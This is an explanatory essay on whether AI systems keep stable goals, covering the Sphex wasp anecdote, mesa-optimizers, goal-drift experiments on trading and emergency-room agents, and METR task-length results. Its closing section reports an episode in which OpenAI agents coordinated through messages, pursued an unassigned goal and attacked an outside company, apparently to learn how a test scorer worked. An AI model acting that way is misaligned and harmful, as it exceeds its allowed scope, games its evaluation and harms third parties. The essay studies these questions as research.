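In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. Hofstadter and Dennett took the anecdote from books by an engineer, Wooldridge. His apparent source, a popular work of 1931, reports in the same paragraph that another wasp did eventually stop repeating herself. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who invented the test, had also observed both outcomes.

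| Date and wasps | Result of moving the prey |
|---|---|
| 1879, yellow-winged *Sphex* | One wasp repeated the visit 40 times. In another colony, some wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three moves. |
| About 1900, one American *Sphex* | She changed her routine after four moves on two days and after seven on another. |
| 1941, *Ammophila adriaansei* | The wasps repeated the visit up to 20 times and then stopped. |
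| 1959, *Ammophila sabulosa* | The wasps repeated the visit three or four times at most. |
| 1985, 31 *Sphex* | Twelve repeated it all 15 times and ten broke out earlier. Nine gave up or did not finish. |

Repeating the visit can also be useful. Some species turn round inside the burrow to pull the prey in, so the visit is part of the manoeuvre. Jane Brockmann, who ran the 1985 test, thought the repetition was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that can get stuck in the nest. Another researcher watched a wasp whose caterpillar slid down a steep slope six times. On the seventh attempt, the wasp took hold of it by the middle, dragged it above the opening and braked it with her legs while she turned.

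The wasp is therefore a poor example of an animal locked into a fixed sequence. Her escape from the loop doesn't prove that she has the goal of feeding her young, since a second inherited rule could make her drop the visit after several failures. The routine is also inherited, so it is at best an analogy for what a network learns. But the story's history shows the risk of inferring from one artificial test that a system has no goals. Brockmann's wasps differed under identical conditions, so a test of a single wasp could have suggested either that wasps are locked into the routine or that they can escape it.

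### An objective learned in training

Hubinger and colleagues agree that most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that evolution selected. But evolution also produced human brains, which search for ways to reach their own goals, so people do things with no evolutionary precedent, such as building computers. Training might likewise produce a neural network that searches for ways to reach its own goals.

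"Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally among possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone isn't enough, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it reliably keeps water in the bottle. The training procedure is an optimizer because it searches for good parameters. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer.

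A network's objective can differ from the one used to train it. Suppose that training rewards an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door happens to be red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things do equally well in training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the second agent would skilfully go to a red object instead of the door every time, because its goal is stable but wrong.

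Such a network would still count as amortized under the definition used here, since it uses the same parameters for every query. An amortized network could therefore have a stable goal. Its weights could store an objective and a way of searching, which the network would apply to situations unlike any in training.

Hubinger and colleagues presented this as a possibility and wrote that the conditions for it were very poorly understood. They also assumed, while acknowledging that they might be wrong, that a network that searches will have a coherent objective. Researchers have since found planning inside trained networks, notably the one that plays Sokoban. But the definition also requires an objective that the network uses to score plans, which is harder to find than a plan. A search also doesn't always decide what the network does, as the overridden look-ahead in Leela's chess network suggests.

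### Goals given in a prompt

Developers usually give an AI agent its goal in words, so the goal doesn't have to be in the weights. If $g$ is the stated goal, $x$ the rest of the situation and $f_g$ a score for how badly an answer serves that goal, training can look for

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,g}\big[ f_g(\hat{y}_\phi(x, g);\, x) \big]$$

Because $g$ varies in training, the mapping has to learn to use it, just as the network that saw a new random pairing in every sequence had to learn to use the pairs. The mapping amortizes the work of pursuing a goal, so it can then pursue goals that did not appear in training. How stable that pursuit is depends on how steady the weight the mapping gives to $g$ remains as the rest of the input grows.

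Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether language models keep pursuing a given goal by having them manage shares for a fictional company. The system prompt, the instructions at the start of the input, set a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Emails and news stories then pushed the agent towards profit instead, without instructing it to change its goal.

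How well the agents kept to their goal during the task depended on how firmly the system prompt stated it. When the prompt simply told them to maximize profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, on a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (maximum drift). Adding that profit was the "one and only goal" and that the agents should ignore emissions nearly eliminated the drift, although the goal was the same in both versions.

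The agents had more trouble in another test, where they first pursued profit as a temporary step and then had to return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after a first phase of over 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Some agents bought the right new shares but failed to sell the old ones, so they drifted more through inaction than through action.

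To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so context length alone was not the main cause. Next they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its earlier replies with meaningless strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, as if the agents were copying the pattern of what came before. Most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

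A learned mapping could well behave this way. In most text, what a writer has just been doing is strong evidence of what comes next, so a mapping trained on text should weight it heavily. Earlier actions could then outweigh the stated goal when the two conflict, much as the system in the invented disease example gave too much weight to whichever clue had mattered most in training.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

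Newer models resist the original pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the share-trading test with seven models or variants from 2025, and none drifted by more than a minor amount over 30 steps. They measured drift by

$$GD = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{wrong}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

where $B_{\text{right}}$ is the money in shares that suit the goal, $B_{\text{wrong}}$ the money in shares that don't, and $B_{\text{total}}$ the whole budget. An agent with $90 of every $100 in the right shares and $10 in the wrong ones scores 0.1. But an agent with $80 in the right shares and $20 in cash scores 0.1 as well, although it has bought nothing that conflicts with its goal.

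Next, the researchers gave each model the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal, and had the model continue for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal in their own runs, continued GPT-4o mini's drift. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

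GPT-5-mini recovered reliably when the system prompt said that the budget included the shares it already held, and struggled when the prompt left this out. Some apparent loss of the goal may therefore be a reasonable misreading of the task.

In a further test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then edited the system prompt to read as if it had asked for low emissions from the start. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. The models that failed to switch were steady because of their own earlier behaviour, not because of the goal they had been given.

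In tests by Menon and colleagues, models that followed the system prompt more strictly did not consistently drift less. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B came next, although it was among the models most prone to inherited drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user, but they had switched goals without difficulty in the previous test.

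The results changed again in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while administrators' messages and patients' deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift much better here than in the share-trading test. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, which had resisted the ordinary pressure when trading shares, drifted under it in the emergency room. The better recovery may be because the task was simpler. Values from training may also have made the models reluctant to rank insurance above need, in which case what counts as drift from the prompt could reflect a more stable aim.

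The share-trading test had only ten runs per condition, and the emergency-room test had only five. Both tasks also offered a choice between two clearly opposed goals, which is rare in real work. Neither study tested goals that a model acquires in training, which are the goals that shard theory and Hubinger and colleagues address.

### Written plans

A written record can spread drift from a goal or help prevent it. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued runs started by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own, apparently because Claude's reasoning contained reminders of the goal. Claude bought some of the wrong shares when it continued GPT-4o mini's runs. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, but the pattern is consistent with the results for the newer models.

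Notes matter because each forward pass starts from the text in the model's context. An agent with a 1% chance of losing sight of its goal at each step, and no way to recover it, has only a 13% chance of still being on course after 200 steps. If it keeps the goal in a file and rereads it often enough to have a 50% chance of recovering from a lapse at each step, it will be on course about 98% of the time, however long the task takes. The weights are the same in both cases, so the stable goal belongs to the agent as a whole, including its notes, and testing only the network would miss it.

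### Long tasks

Amortized systems are completing longer and longer tasks, which they could not do if they were unable to keep to a goal. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would take. This was about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. By May 2026, METR had estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. As Menon and colleagues note, METR had earlier found that the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

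An agent can't finish a 16-hour task if it forgets what the task is, so these results are good evidence of growing stability within a task. The evidence is indirect, because an agent that fails may have lost its goal or lacked a skill. The results provide little evidence about stability across tasks, since each task comes with its own stated goal.

An agent can also seem far less coherent than its abilities would suggest and still outperform people who rarely contradict themselves. Suppose a person works at a speed of 1, with 95% of the effort helping the goal and 5% undoing earlier work, so net progress is 0.9. An agent works 20 times as fast, but 40% of its effort works against the other 60%. Its net progress is 20 × 0.2 = 4, more than four times the person's. The comparison fails where one wrong step is fatal or irreversible, but in much ordinary work, mistakes only waste time.

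In August 2026, METR reported on a long episode in which many of OpenAI's agents persistently pursued one goal that nobody had given them. The agents were supposed to work separately on a security test, but they exchanged messages, and many joined an attack on an outside company. METR judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scorer worked. An interest in the scorer is closer to reward-seeking than one would expect from Turner's essay, although an agent might also study the scorer simply to complete the task.

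The episode is strong evidence against the idea that such systems are too scattered to keep pursuing a goal that nobody assigned them. However, all the agents faced the same test, and the shared messages could keep reminding each of them what the others were doing. A stable goal in the weights would explain their persistence, but so would learned responses to a situation that stayed the same throughout.
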